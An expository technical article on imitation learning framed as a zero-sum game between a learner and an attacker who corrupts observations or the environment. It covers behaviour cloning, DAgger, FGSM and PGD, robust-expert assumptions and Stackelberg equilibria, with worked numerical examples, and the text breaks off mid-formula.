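# Imitation Learning as a Zero-Sum Game Between a Learner and an Attacker

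## Imitation learning, attacks on policies, and zero-sum games

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that turn an expert's demonstrations into a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers use it where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing down a reward for it, as in driving, grasping or walking. The policy never copies the expert perfectly, usually because there is too little data or the model is too crude. In a harsher setting, an attacker corrupts the policy's observations or its environment to make the policy stray as far as possible from what the expert would have done. The learner tries to keep this imitation error small, so the two play a zero-sum game over its size.

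### States, policies and the imitation loss

The usual model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps), and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. In the imitation setting of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner gets the expert's states and actions but no rewards, and the expert can be any policy, good or bad.

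The expert is $\pi^e$, the learner is $\pi$, and the policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could produce (for example, every setting of one neural network's weights). The imitation loss $\ell(a, a')$ measures how far the learner's action $a$ is from the expert's action $a'$ at a single step. For a game controller with a few buttons, it can be 0 if the actions match and 1 if they don't. For a robot arm, squared distance is a natural choice.

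Robots rarely observe the state directly. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the state from the observation, such as a camera image. An attacker might attack either one.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest average loss on that dataset. Theorists often assume realizability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains a policy that reproduces the expert exactly.

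A policy, however, influences its own future inputs. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up in a slightly wrong place, which the demonstrations cover less well, so it is more likely to err again. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its next photograph is the same whether or not it mislabelled the last one.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the learner errs with probability $p$ at each step while it is on the expert's path, and never returns to the path after its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) argues informally that the first error falls on step $t$ with probability $p(1-p)^{t-1}$, and that the learner then loses the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Summed over $t$, the expected loss is about $pH^2/2$ when $pH$ is small. With $p = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner loses 4.9 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did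 not spread. Doubling the horizon raises the loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2p$, and on some problems the excess is of that order. They saw the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a linear controller learned to steer from a human's demonstrations. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls from the track. The laps were nearly all alike, and the controller could not learn from them how to recover.

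How badly errors must compound depends a good deal on the type of action. Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action) does better than the old bound. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all time steps, their bound on the lost reward grows only linearly in $H$, and doesn't grow with $H$ at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, the growth is quadratic again.

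This favorable result relies on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when actions are discrete, such as button presses, but not when they are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially in the horizon. This holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, so that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. The proof applies to learners that are also smooth and deterministic and learn only from the demonstrations.

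The proof already resembles a game. There are two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one is real. Each expert stabilises its own world but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly, and any learner that imitates well destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions, or no action, did better over time than every learned policy they tried.

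Among the learned policies, those that executed actions in short blocks without new observations in between (action chunking) did best. Because of the same lower bound, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies changes in execution and data collection instead of changes in the learning rule. These are worst cases, though. On Walker2d, a simulated walker with continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task.

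### DAgger

If the problem is that the learner has no labels for the states its own mistakes lead to, the obvious fix is to get those labels. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current learner and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
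4. Add the new pairs to the data, retrain on everything so far, and go back to step 2.

In the racing game, the DAgger controller no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never demonstrated what to do when right beside one. DAgger collected labeled examples of those positions, and its player learned to get free.

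In the theory, the factor $H^2$ becomes $uH$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, but if a mistake is irrecoverable, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1. This case is the closest to the game with an attacker, where the payoff is also imitation error.

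*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows, however, that in the worst case querying the expert does not improve on behaviour cloning at all. DAgger also needs an expert who can supply an action for any state on demand. This is easy for a program, such as the planner with full access to the game's internals used in the Mario experiment, but tedious for a person.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

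The setting described so far has no attacker trying to make the learner fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model go wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such inputs exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large one.

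Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows from this directly. Let the attacker change each coordinate of the input by at most $\varepsilon$. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$s' = s + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s\, \ell(\pi(s), a^e)\big),$$

where $a^e$ is the expert's action in the true state, which stays fixed because the attacker changes only what the learner sees.

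The linear policy $\pi(s) = 3s_1 - 2s_2 + s_3$ outputs 2 at the state $s = (1, 1, 1)$. If the expert's action is 1.8, the squared loss is 0.04. The gradient of the loss with respect to the state has signs $(+, -, +)$, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes the learner's input to $(1.1, 0.9, 1.1)$. The learner then outputs 2.6, and the loss rises sixteenfold to 0.64. The action moves by 0.6, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $3 + 2 + 1$. With a hundred inputs and weights of the same average absolute size, changing each input by 0.1 in this way would move the action by 20.

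Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated, smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step, it moves any coordinate that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit, then recomputes the gradient at the new point. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the example policy outputs 2.24, then 2.48, then 2.6, where the change reaches its limit of 0.1. For a linear policy, PGD ends at the same point that FGSM reaches in one step. The extra steps help on curved functions, where the best direction changes along the way. In imitation learning, FGSM also fails to find a harmful change when the learner matches the expert exactly at $s$, because the squared loss has zero gradient there. Starting PGD from a random point inside the permitted range avoids this problem.

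Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network trained with random noise on every pixel still misclassified at least 86% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each input that maximises the loss, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points, it kept reaching nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is evidence rather than proof, since such a search could miss a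 few isolated inputs with much higher loss. The defence was also incomplete, as accuracy under their strongest attacks stayed above 89% on digits but was only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

The same attacks work on policies. Schott and colleagues cite work from 2017 that fooled deep Q-networks, which choose actions by estimating future reward. An attack can harm a policy more than a classifier because a wrong action also changes the states that follow, so the attack and the compounding error make each other worse. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* that attacks are a particular concern for imitation because it is hard to recover from errors.

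### Zero-sum games and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number, the payoff, describes the outcome for both. Consider a robot with a camera and joint sensors. The learner chooses which to rely on, the attacker chooses which to corrupt, and the payoff is the imitation error (with invented numbers):

| | Attack the camera | Attack the joint sensors |
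|---|---|---|
| **Rely on the camera** | 4 | 1 |
| **Rely on the joint sensors** | 2 | 3 |

A single row or column is a pure strategy. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed choice by the other player. For example, if the attacker targets the camera, the learner's best response is to rely on the joint sensors, which gives an error of 2.

The error depends on who moves first. If the learner commits first, the worst-case errors for its two rows are 4 and 3, so it chooses the second row and the error is 3, the minimax. If the attacker commits first, the learner can limit the error to 2 or 1, depending on the attacker's strategy, so the attacker chooses the strategy that gives 2, the maximin. None of the four cells is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

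The players can also use mixed strategies, which are random choices among pure strategies, drawn before play. If the learner relies on the camera a quarter of the time, the expected error is 2.5 under either attack. If the attacker targets each sensor half the time, the expected error is 2.5 whatever the learner does. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a saddle point, and the value of the game is 2.5.

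Von Neumann proved that the minimax and maximin values of a finite game are equal when players can use mixed strategies. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) uses this result to connect games with learning. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) describes Sion's extension to players who choose from convex, compact sets. The extension also requires a payoff with a suitable shape, such as one that is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, and there is usually no reason to expect this with neural networks.

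A player's regret over repeated rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Savage in 1951 and its use in repeated games to Hannan in 1957. Suppose the learner starts with the camera, the attacker always hits the sensor in use, and after each round the learner switches to the best response to the last attack. Over four rounds the errors are 4, 3, 4 and 3, a total of 14. Sticking with either sensor would have given a total error of 10 against the same four attacks. The regret is therefore 4, or one per round on average, and it keeps growing at that rate as long as both players continue this way.

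A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. Achieving this against an opponent who can predict every move generally requires randomizing or otherwise averaging over strategies. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents the Hedge algorithm, which keeps a weight on each strategy, shrinks it exponentially in the loss that strategy would have incurred, and draws the next move in proportion to the weights. Freund and Schapire showed how to solve a zero-sum game by running a no-regret algorithm against an opponent that plays best responses, a technique that *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) reviews. Ross and colleagues also analyse DAgger in terms of no-regret learning, treating each round of data collection as one round of play, and their guarantee compares the learner with the best policy in hindsight.

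With these pieces the imitation game fits on one line. Let $F$ be the attack set, everything the attacker is allowed to do, and let $L(\pi, f)$ be the imitation error, the expected imitation loss along the trajectories that learner $\pi$ and attacker $f$ produce together. The learner solves

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{f \in F}\; L(\pi, f).$$

This resembles the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with one large difference. Their attacker alters inputs from a fixed distribution, whereas here each attack also affects which states come next.

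The term "adversarial imitation learning" usually refers to something other than a game between a learner and an attacker. In GAIL, the best-known example, the second player is a discriminator, a network that measures how far the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's. It does not interfere with the sensors or the world. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) treats behaviour cloning, GAIL and DAgger all as games of this type.

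## The payoff and what the attacker may change

The imitation error in the min-max formula depends on what the attacker corrupts and on which state one puts to the expert. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell\big(a_h, \pi^e(s_h)\big)\right],$$

which is $L(\pi, f)$ with its parts spelled out. Here $s_h$ is the state at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action the learner takes after the attacker has interfered, and $\pi^e(s_h)$ is what the expert would have done in that state.

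### Why imitation error and not reward

Most work on attacked policies uses reward as the payoff. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), for example, the attacker tries to minimise the agent's total reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the agent's.

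An imitation learner has no reward to use as the payoff, but its disagreement with the expert can still be measured. Ross and colleagues justify this substitute by aiming for a guarantee that holds for any cost function, so the learner doesn't need the true one. Like DAgger, the method of Wang and colleagues needs an expert available during training.

Because $J$ includes the attacker, a low imitation error in undisturbed runs is weak evidence of a low $J$. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies imitation of several experts who play against one another, and compares policies by their occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies with which they visit each state and action. Even a learner that matches the experts' occupancy measures exactly can be highly exploitable, because the match covers only the situations that the experts' own play reaches, and an opponent can lead the learner into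 others.

### Sensory and physical attacks

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of attack. In a sensory attack, the attacker replaces the observation $s_h$ by $f(s_h)$, and the world carries on from the true state. With $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states and $P$ for the transition probabilities, a trajectory $\tau$ has likelihood

$$p_{\text{sensory}}(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi\big(a_h \mid f(s_h)\big)\, P\big(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h\big).$$

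In a physical attack, the attacker moves the world itself to $f(s_h)$. The learner sees the new state correctly, and the next state follows from it:

$$p_{\text{physical}}(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi\big(a_h \mid f(s_h)\big)\, P\big(s_{h+1} \mid f(s_h), a_h\big).$$

The formulas differ only in the state from which $P$ continues, but their consequences are quite different, as a small example shows. A car is $s$ metres to the right of the lane's centre. Each action shifts the car sideways, so that $s_{h+1} = s_h + a_h$ without an attack, and the expert steers straight back to the centre, $\pi^e(s) = -s$. The learner is an exact copy of the expert, the loss is the absolute difference between their actions, and the attacker adds 0.1 to the state at each of two steps.

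| Attack | Step | State before the attack | Learner sees | Learner's action | Expert's action before the attack | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Sensory | 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Physical | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.1 at every step, so $J = 0.2$ under either attack. No attack limited to changes of 0.1 can raise $J$ above 0.2 against this learner, since its loss at each step equals the size of the change. But under the sensory attack, the car ends up 10 cm left of the centre while its sensor reads zero. Under the physical attack, someone pushes the car to the right twice, and it steers back to where it should be each time, so $J$ is 0.2 even though the car makes no mistake.

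The sensory attack has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, the state-adversarial Markov decision process of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). An ordinary model of partial observation doesn't capture this attack, because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, while an attacker picks the worst one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this setting from robust Markov decision processes, in which the worst case concerns the transition probabilities. Physical attacks are closer to robust Markov decision processes, since $P(\cdot \mid f(s), a)$ is in effect a new transition rule, although an attacker that chooses the dynamics directly has more freedom. Both attacks happen while the policy runs and leave the demonstrations unchanged,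 unlike data poisoning.

The attack set $F$ usually limits the size of the change, for example to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, but it can also limit the timing. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) let an attacker disturb both the observations and the actions of a walking robot, but penalize it for every step at which it does so. They argue that an attacker that interferes all the time wastes effort on states where the robot is stable anyway. The policy can also detect constant interference, and it then learns to be cautious in general instead of fixing its weak spots. With the penalty, the attacker must find the few moments when a disturbance makes the robot fall.

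### The robust-expert assumption

Wang and colleagues assume a robust expert, one whose action does not change under any allowed attack:

$$\pi^e(f(s)) = \pi^e(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } f \in F.$$

Under a sensory attack, the assumption makes perfect imitation possible. If the learner copies the expert exactly, its action $\pi^e(f(s))$ equals the required action $\pi^e(s)$, and $J$ is zero whatever the attacker does. Under a physical attack, the assumption means it doesn't matter whether one asks the expert about the state before the push or after it.

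The favourable case is a change that leaves the right action the same, such as a sticker on a stop sign. A competent driver still stops, so a learner that fails to stop has made a real mistake. In the opposite case, the attacker changes the right action, for example by pushing a walking robot to the left, and a good expert responds to the push.

The car example shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails. Under the physical attack, a passive car that never steers drifts to 0.1 and then to 0.2. Its first action matches the expert's action for $s_1 = 0$, and its second is 0.1 off the expert's action for $s_2 = 0.1$, so its $J$ is 0.1, half that of the exact copy. Over two steps, minimising $J$ would therefore select the passive car, even though it drifts out of its lane. Beyond three steps, the passive car's growing drift gives the copy the lower $J$, but the copy's score is still wrong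 at any length. Asking the expert about the state after the push fixes this by changing the loss to $\ell(a_h, \pi^e(f(s_h)))$. The copy then scores 0 and the passive car 0.3.

For robots with continuous states, the assumption is stronger than it looks. If the attacker may move any state by up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the expert must act identically in any two states less than $\varepsilon$ apart. When the state space has no gaps, a chain of such steps connects any two states, so the expert must take the same action everywhere. A robust expert can therefore vary its action with the state only if the attack set is restricted or the states fall into well-separated groups. Joint angles don't form such groups, but photographs of road signs plausibly do, since no small sticker turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign.

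A weaker and often more realistic assumption is that the expert's action changes by at most $K$ times the change in the state. An exact copy of the expert then has $J \le HK\varepsilon$ under a sensory attack. Some of this error is unavoidable. In the car example, $K = 1$, and a learner that sees 0 might be at −0.1 or 0.1, where the expert's actions are 0.1 and −0.1. Any single response is off by at least 0.1 in one of these two states.

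### From imitation error to lost return

Users of a robot normally care whether it does its job, and only indirectly whether it agrees with an expert. The performance-difference lemma links the two. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, or return, of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, where the reward may be one that nobody has written down. Let $Q^e_h(s, a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert chooses all later actions.

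Now hand control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Start with the expert acting throughout, then let the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it acts throughout. Each change alters the return only through the one action that has changed hands, and the sum of the changes is

$$G(\pi^e) - G(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h}\Big[Q^e_h\big(s, \pi^e(s)\big) - Q^e_h\big(s, \pi(s)\big)\Big],$$

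where $d_h$ is the distribution of states at step $h$ when the learner acts. Ross and colleagues prove their guarantee for DAgger in the same way.

A sensory attack fits in without extra work. A learner behind a corrupted sensor takes the action $\pi(f(s))$ in the true state $s$, so together they make up one more policy, $\pi \circ f$, in an unchanged world. Take the 0–1 loss, which counts disagreements, and suppose that $Q^e$ always lies between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$. Where the actions agree, the term in the sum is zero, and where they disagree it is at most $2Q_{\max}$. Hence

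$$G(\pi^e) - G(\pi \circ f) \;\le\; 2\,Q_{\max}\, J(\pi, f) \;=\; 2\,Q_{\max}\, H\, \delta,$$

where $\delta = J/H$ is the average loss per step.

Wang and colleagues state the bound as $2\,Q_{\max}\,\delta$, which is correct if $\delta$ is the error summed over the whole episode. But their $J$ is a sum over steps, while their state distribution is an average over steps. If $\delta$ is the expected loss under that average distribution, the bound is missing a factor of $H$.

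A learner that drives off a cliff shows why the bound needs the horizon as a factor. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes such a learner, which agrees perfectly with the expert after it goes over the edge, because the expert would also go straight in mid-air. Suppose the task lasts 100 steps and arriving gives a reward of 1, so that $Q_{\max} = 1$. A learner that drives over the edge at the first step disagrees with the expert once in 100 steps, so $\delta = 0.01$. Without the factor, the bound on the lost return would be 0.02, but the learner has lost the entire reward of 1. The corrected bound of 2 allows for this loss. The corresponding bound of Ross and colleagues does contain the horizon, and it uses $u$, their largest cost of a single mistake, in place of $2Q_{\max}$.

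The correction does not affect the claim that zero imitation error means zero lost return, but it does change how small the error has to be. On a task of 1,000 steps, an average loss of 0.001 per step still allows one fatal mistake per episode.

With continuous actions, exact agreement is unrealistic, so the guarantee instead requires $Q^e$ to change gradually with the action. If $Q^e$ changes by at most $C$ per unit of action, the lost return is at most $C$ times the summed distance between the actions. Squared distance gives a weaker guarantee, because squaring makes small distances much smaller. If the squared distances over $H$ steps sum to $J$, the lost return is at most $C\sqrt{HJ}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For example, a total squared error of 0.01 over 100 steps permits a summed distance of 1. $C$ can also be very large near the edge of a cliff.

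Physical attacks need a different comparison. The lemma compares two policies in the same world, and a physical attack changes the world. Write $G_f$ for the return when the attacker $f$ is at work. The gap between an expert left in peace and a learner under attack splits into two parts:

$$G(\pi^e) - G_f(\pi) = \underbrace{G(\pi^e) - G_f(\pi^e)}_{\text{harm to the expert}} + \underbrace{G_f(\pi^e) - G_f(\pi)}_{\text{shortfall in imitation}}.$$

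Imitation error bounds only the second part, and only if the expert is robust or is asked about the state after the attack. Suppose that the car from the example incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the centre just after each push. The exact copy's total penalty over the two steps is then 0.2. The expert's total would also be 0.2 under the same attack, and zero without it. The copy's shortfall is therefore zero, and the whole gap of 0.2 between the attacked copy and the unattacked expert is harm that the attacker would also have done to the expert.

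A physical attack can lower even a robust expert's return. If an attacker pushes a car back ten metres on a straight road, the right action is still to drive straight on, but the car arrives later. Reports of robustness to physical attacks should therefore include the expert's return under the same attack. Without it, readers can't tell whether a poor score comes from a poor learner or from an attack that no policy could withstand.

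### When a higher loss is not an error

The players' interests in $J$ are opposed by construction, but training does not always use the loss that people care about. When there are only a few discrete actions, the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, but gradient methods cannot minimize it because it is flat except where it jumps. Practitioners instead use a smooth surrogate, typically the cross-entropy (also called the log loss).

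*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that replacing the 0–1 loss with the cross-entropy is safe for the defender but not for the attacker. The cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so a defender who lowers it far enough also reduces the errors. An attacker who increases it raises only the upper bound, which may not cause any more errors.

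Their example concerns a classifier with $K$ classes, which we can read as a policy with $K$ actions. Suppose $K = 10$ and the first action is correct. One attack makes the policy assign probability 0.11 to the first action, 0.09 to the second and 0.10 to each of the others. The policy still narrowly picks the correct action, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another attack changes the probabilities to 0.49 for the first action, 0.51 for the second and zero for the rest. The policy now picks the wrong action, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first attack, which causes no error.

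Robey and colleagues also work through a case with an explicit budget, in which the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. A linear classifier gives three classes the scores $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. At the input $(0, -1)$ these are $(1, 0, 0)$, so it correctly picks the first class. To maximise the cross-entropy, the attacker moves the input straight up to $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the classifier is still correct. Moving it diagonally to about $(0.57, -0.43)$ would give scores of $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, and the classifier would wrongly pick the third class. The cross-entropy is 0.97 after the upward move and 0.92 after the diagonal one, so the attacker chooses a move that fails over one that would succeed.

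Both examples rely on a policy that takes its most probable action. A learner that samples its action from the probabilities would err 89% of the time under the first attack on ten actions and 51% under the second, so maximising cross-entropy would pick the more harmful attack. At a single step, the two losses rank attacks identically for such a learner, since both depend only on the probability of the right action. The objection is therefore strongest for deterministic policies with discrete actions. For these policies, the problem is worse in a sequential task than in classification, because an attack that leaves the action unchanged also leaves the trajectory unchanged, so it causes no later errors.

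To fix this, Robey and colleagues give the players different objectives. Their attack, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), searches each wrong class for the allowed change that maximises the margin, which is that class's score minus the right class's score. It then keeps the change with the largest margin. If this margin is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if the true maximum is not positive, no error exists within the budget. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the inputs this attacker finds. The result is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains the solution of another, and it is no longer zero-sum.

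Robey and colleagues tested BETA on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Ordinary PGD training suffers from robust overfitting: accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. Against a 40-step PGD attack, their PGD-trained network fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last. With BETA in training, using the same ten attack steps, the figures were 45.2% and 45.0%. The decline almost disappeared, but the peak was no higher, so BETA offers little to someone who stops PGD training at the right moment. BETA training also takes considerably more computation, because it needs a separate search for every wrong class.

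BETA did better as a test of finished networks. On nine strong published models, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ran about five times faster on average. The evidence supports the argument about weak attackers more clearly than it supports a large gain for defenders. All of it comes from image classification, which involves no trajectories or experts.

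For continuous control, the objection often doesn't apply. If the loss is the distance between actions, and that distance is what one wants to keep small, the attacker maximises the right quantity rather than a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless give up the zero-sum game for their humanoid robots, citing the same worry about weak attackers. Their attacker maximises its own value, based on a reward for making the robot fall, minus the value of the motion policy. The worry carries over less directly than they suggest, because they train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which can maximise a discontinuous reward without a smooth substitute. A better reason for their choice is that falling matters more to them than the rest of the robot's reward, and a separate objective lets them express that priority.

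### Attackers with a goal of their own

Real attackers may want to cause one particular behaviour rather than imitation error in itself. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) consider such attackers in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*. An attacker might make a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, steer it past a particular shop, or make a recommender system promote certain products. The victim's reward may hardly fall in these cases, so a defence based on detecting lost reward can miss these attacks.

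Yamabe and colleagues use imitation learning to build such an attack. The attacker has a few demonstrations of the behaviour it wants and learns which false observations to show the victim so that the victim reproduces it. In effect, the attacker is the imitator and the victim is part of its environment. The attacker does not need the victim's network weights, and in one version of the attack it doesn't need to see the victim's actions either.

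They tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks in opposing pairs, such as opening and closing a window. With 20 demonstrations, the attacker made a victim trained to open the window earn an average of 3,962 points for closing it. A policy trained to close the window earned 4,543, and random noise in the observations produced only 947. The attack was much less effective when the goal was to open the window, earning 566 points out of a possible 4,508. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to a larger difference between the victim's normal behavior and the behavior the attacker wanted.

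Adversarial training against reward-minimising attackers was an unreliable defence. In four of the ten tasks, the best attack scored higher on average against an adversarially trained policy than against an undefended one, and it still scored 4,270 points on the window-closing task. On one task, pulling a handle, adversarial training did cut the attacker's score from 4,268 to 532. Smoothing, which penalises a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly, worked more consistently and limited the window-closing attack to about 485 points. But it can greatly reduce performance on the original task. Weighting the penalty towards the early steps, as Yamabe and colleagues propose, raised performance without an attack by 28.2% on average over uniform smoothing, but left the policy highly vulnerable on one task, closing a drawer.

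The minimax guarantee on imitation error does cover such attackers. Suppose that a learner's worst-case error is

$$v = \max_{f \in F} J(\pi, f).$$

An attacker who wants congestion at a crossing must still choose some $f$, and if that $f$ lies in $F$, the imitation error it causes is at most $v$, whatever the motive. The performance-difference lemma holds for any reward, including the attacker's own, so it then limits what the attacker can gain. Under a sensory attack and the 0–1 loss, the attacker's return is at most $2Q_{\max}v$ higher than it would have been under the expert's behaviour, where $Q_{\max}$ now bounds the attacker's future reward. In a related result, Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for every target behaviour, the attacker's gain is small if attacks barely change the victim's actions.

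Imitation error has an advantage over reward as a payoff. A guarantee on reward lets the attacker choose among all behaviours that earn about the same, whereas a guarantee on imitation error keeps the learner near the expert's behaviour. The experiments support this only indirectly, because none of the defences that Yamabe and colleagues tested minimises worst-case imitation error. Smoothing comes close when the policy already matches its expert in undisturbed runs.

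The guarantee covers only attackers in $F$, so it does not cover one that changes a coordinate by $2\varepsilon$ when the learner trained against changes of up to $\varepsilon$. Also, $v$ does not measure harm. If the worst-case error is one disagreement per 100 steps, the attacker can choose the step where it happens. Braking late at an empty junction and failing to brake for a pedestrian add the same amount to $J$, so the attacker in the training game has no reason to prefer the second. A real attacker might prefer it.

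If someone can supply costs, the payoff can use them instead. Ross and Bagnell propose AggreVaTe, a variant of DAgger that weighs each mistake by its consequences. The learner runs up to a random step and tries an action. The expert then takes over, and the learner records the cost the expert incurs from there on. Training minimises this cost instead of the number of disagreements, so driving off the cliff is heavily penalised even though the expert is easy to imitate afterwards.

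Ross and Bagnell point out a weakness in their own method. Suppose a short road runs along a narrow ridge and a longer one stays on safe ground. The expert handles the ridge well, so its cost from there on is low, and the learner heads for the ridge. If no policy in $\Pi$ can drive the ridge, the learner eventually falls off, although it could have taken the safe road. An attacker makes this worse, because the recorded costs assume that an expert with clean sensors will finish the drive, but in the game the learner must finish it while under attack.

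## Which equilibrium the game has

An engineer fixes a policy's weights when deploying it. An attacker who gets a copy can then study it for months before choosing an attack, and the policy can't react to that choice. This order of moves makes the game a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the attacker as follower. The learner's best choice is the policy with the lowest worst-case error, which solves the min-max problem over $J(\pi, f)$.

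A Nash equilibrium involves no order of moves. It is a pair $(\pi^*, f^*)$ with

$$J(\pi^*, f) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, f^*) \;\le\; J(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } f \in F.$$

Whether the two solutions agree determines how much the learner loses by having to move first.

### The leader's problem

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, treat the adversarial training of classifiers as a game in which the classifier moves first. They prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when each weight lies between fixed limits and the loss is continuous, and that the classifier's equilibrium strategy solves the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The equilibrium exists because the worst-case loss varies continuously with the weights, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a minimum.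 The same argument applies to imitation over a finite horizon if the policy, the loss and the dynamics are continuous and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$.

The follower's problem is harder in imitation, because each attack also affects which states come later. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* shows that, for a fixed policy, choosing sensory attacks is itself a Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false observations $\hat s$ it may show. With imitation loss as the payoff, showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ earns the attacker

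$$r(s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, \ell\big(a, \pi^e(s)\big),$$

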